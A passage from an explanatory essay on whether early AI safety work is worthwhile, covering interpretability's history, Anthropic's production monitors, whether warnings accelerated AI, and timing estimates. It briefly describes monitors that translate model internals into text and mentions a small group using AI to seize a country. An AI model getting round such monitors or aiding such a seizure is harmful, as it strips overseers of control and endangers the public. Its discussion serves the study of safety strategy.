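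Interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, falls between these two. *Feature Visualization*, published in 2017 by Chris Olah and colleagues at Google, showed how to make pictures of what individual parts of an image-recognition network respond to. By 2020 Olah's group, then at OpenAI, could trace how a network combined detectors for windows and wheels into a detector for cars. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic applied the general idea to a commercial language model and found millions of internal patterns that corresponded to recognisable concepts. Strengthening one of these patterns made the model keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge.

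The original aim was to explain such networks completely. On 3 December 2026 Jack Lindsey announced in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team was moving away from this aim, towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Complete explanation had proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text was going better. Anthropic's monitors for its models in production are now based on tools that do this, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

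Getting from the first pictures to monitors in daily use took about a decade. That supports the view that some safety research has to proceed in stages, although the newest tools may not depend much on the oldest ones. The history also shows that an early programme can be useful even if it misses its original goal. Anyone who had waited for language models before starting would have had no experienced researchers and fewer methods to adapt.

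None of these programmes has yet made powerful AI safe. METR attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models mostly to their limited abilities. So the early work at least partly passes the test of being worthwhile regardless, but it has not achieved its supporters' main goal.

### Whether the warnings made things worse

A more damaging charge is that early alarm about AI helped to create the companies it warned about. Sam Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Altman credited him with interesting many people in the subject, helping DeepMind to find funding when few investors took it seriously, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Fear of AI also contributed to the creation of Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI largely because of disagreements about safety.

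Altman was partly teasing a critic, and it suits him to present OpenAI as a product of the safety movement, but people on both sides accept the basic history. The 2017 training method strengthens the charge, because it helped turn language models into a product that hundreds of millions of people wanted, which attracted more money and competitors.

One reply is that others would have built the same things a little later. Google researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, while trying to improve machine translation, and they didn't need warnings about AI to prompt them. Christiano made a similar case for his own work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in January 2023. He argued that learning from human feedback had not been very important to companies' profits and that simpler methods worked nearly as well. He also thought that holding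 it back would have led people to underestimate their models for longer, followed by faster and more abrupt change. He had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and he was writing at the very start of the boom that followed ChatGPT.

The worked example gives a rough idea of how much acceleration would cancel the benefit of starting early. Suppose the early work brings AI forward, so that AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next H years instead of the next 30. If half of the first decade's work is wasted, the chance of finishing in time is 1 − 15/H. When H is 22.5, that chance is 33%, the same as for waiting ten years. Early work would therefore do more harm than good if it shortened the wait by more than a quarter. If none of the work were wasted, it would do more harm than good only if it shortened the wait by more than half.

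Nobody knows how much the warnings shortened the time until advanced AI. A few years seems plausible, since they affected who founded the AI companies and when, but had much less effect on the supply of chips and data. The companies might also have been worse without the warnings. Employees who fear the technology started the interpretability teams, signed the statement of July 2026 and sometimes resigned in public. Their presence has not stopped the race and may have made the companies look more responsible than they are.

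Public warnings need separate treatment because most people heard them only after the leading companies existed. Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued in 2023, much as Marcus does, that doomsday talk encourages countries to compete for AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) concludes that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs or mental health. If both are right, public warnings have encouraged governments to race without putting much pressure on them to be careful. But governments had strong military and economic reasons to want AI anyway, so it is hard to say how much the warnings added.

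### When an early start is useless or harmful

Russell's reply to Ng is sound when a task takes a long time, is hard to speed up by adding people, and will still be useful if the technology changes. Training researchers is a good example. So is building the capacity to check whether another country is obeying a treaty, because inspectors and equipment take years to prepare and would be useful for almost any kind of powerful AI.

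The reply fails for work that depends on details nobody can yet know. A safety method designed for one imagined type of machine is likely to end up as MIRI's programme did. The reply also fails for work on faults that companies will fix quickly for commercial reasons, since they would soon have paid someone to do the same work.

Early work can do harm if it makes AI more capable without making it much safer, or if it produces a test that companies pass and then treat as proof of safety. Setting rules too soon can also do harm, as Collingridge warned, because companies and officials will build around them and then resist changing them. Researchers can't always tell in advance whether a project will do such harm. In 2017, for example, it would have been hard to predict that learning from human feedback would matter more to the AI business than to AI safety.

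### What "early" can still mean

Forecasts now put systems that could do AI research without people only a few years away, which makes preparation much less likely to finish in time. If dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next five years, a ten-year programme will always be too late. A two-year project has a 60% chance of finishing in time if it starts now and 40% if it starts next year, so a year's delay lowers the chance by 20 points instead of three. Lindsey's choice of an 18-month horizon makes sense on this view. But long projects are still worth some effort, because the forecasts may be wrong or governments may slow development.

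In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse look beyond the problem of controlling AI. They argue that AI could soon compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They ask readers to imagine the changes of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast while people think and make laws at their usual speed. The three years between the start of the Manhattan Project's main effort and the bombing of Hiroshima would shrink to less than four months.

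MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that many of the problems advanced AI creates can be left to AI systems, which will be much better at solving them. But they think people should not wait to work on problems that will arrive before trustworthy AI help does, or on those where the chance to act will disappear early. For instance, a small group might use AI to seize control of a country, and afterwards it would be too late to ask an AI how to prevent it. They also want people to begin work on the legal status of digital minds and on who may claim resources in space.

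This is a better test than asking how far away a problem is, because people can apply it to each task separately. But it relies on judgements about which opportunities will close, and those can be nearsighted too. Rules for resources in space, for example, seem about as remote as Ng's overcrowded Mars.

The Outer Space Treaty is a precedent for reaching agreements in advance. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in January 1967, two and a half years before anyone walked on the Moon. It banned nuclear weapons in orbit and national claims to territory on the Moon, and it is still in force. Agreement was easier because neither country knew who would reach the Moon first and neither had much to give up. Limits on AI would already require both leading countries to give up a great deal, so the treaty is a better model for agreeing how to divide future gains from AI than for slowing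 the race to develop it.
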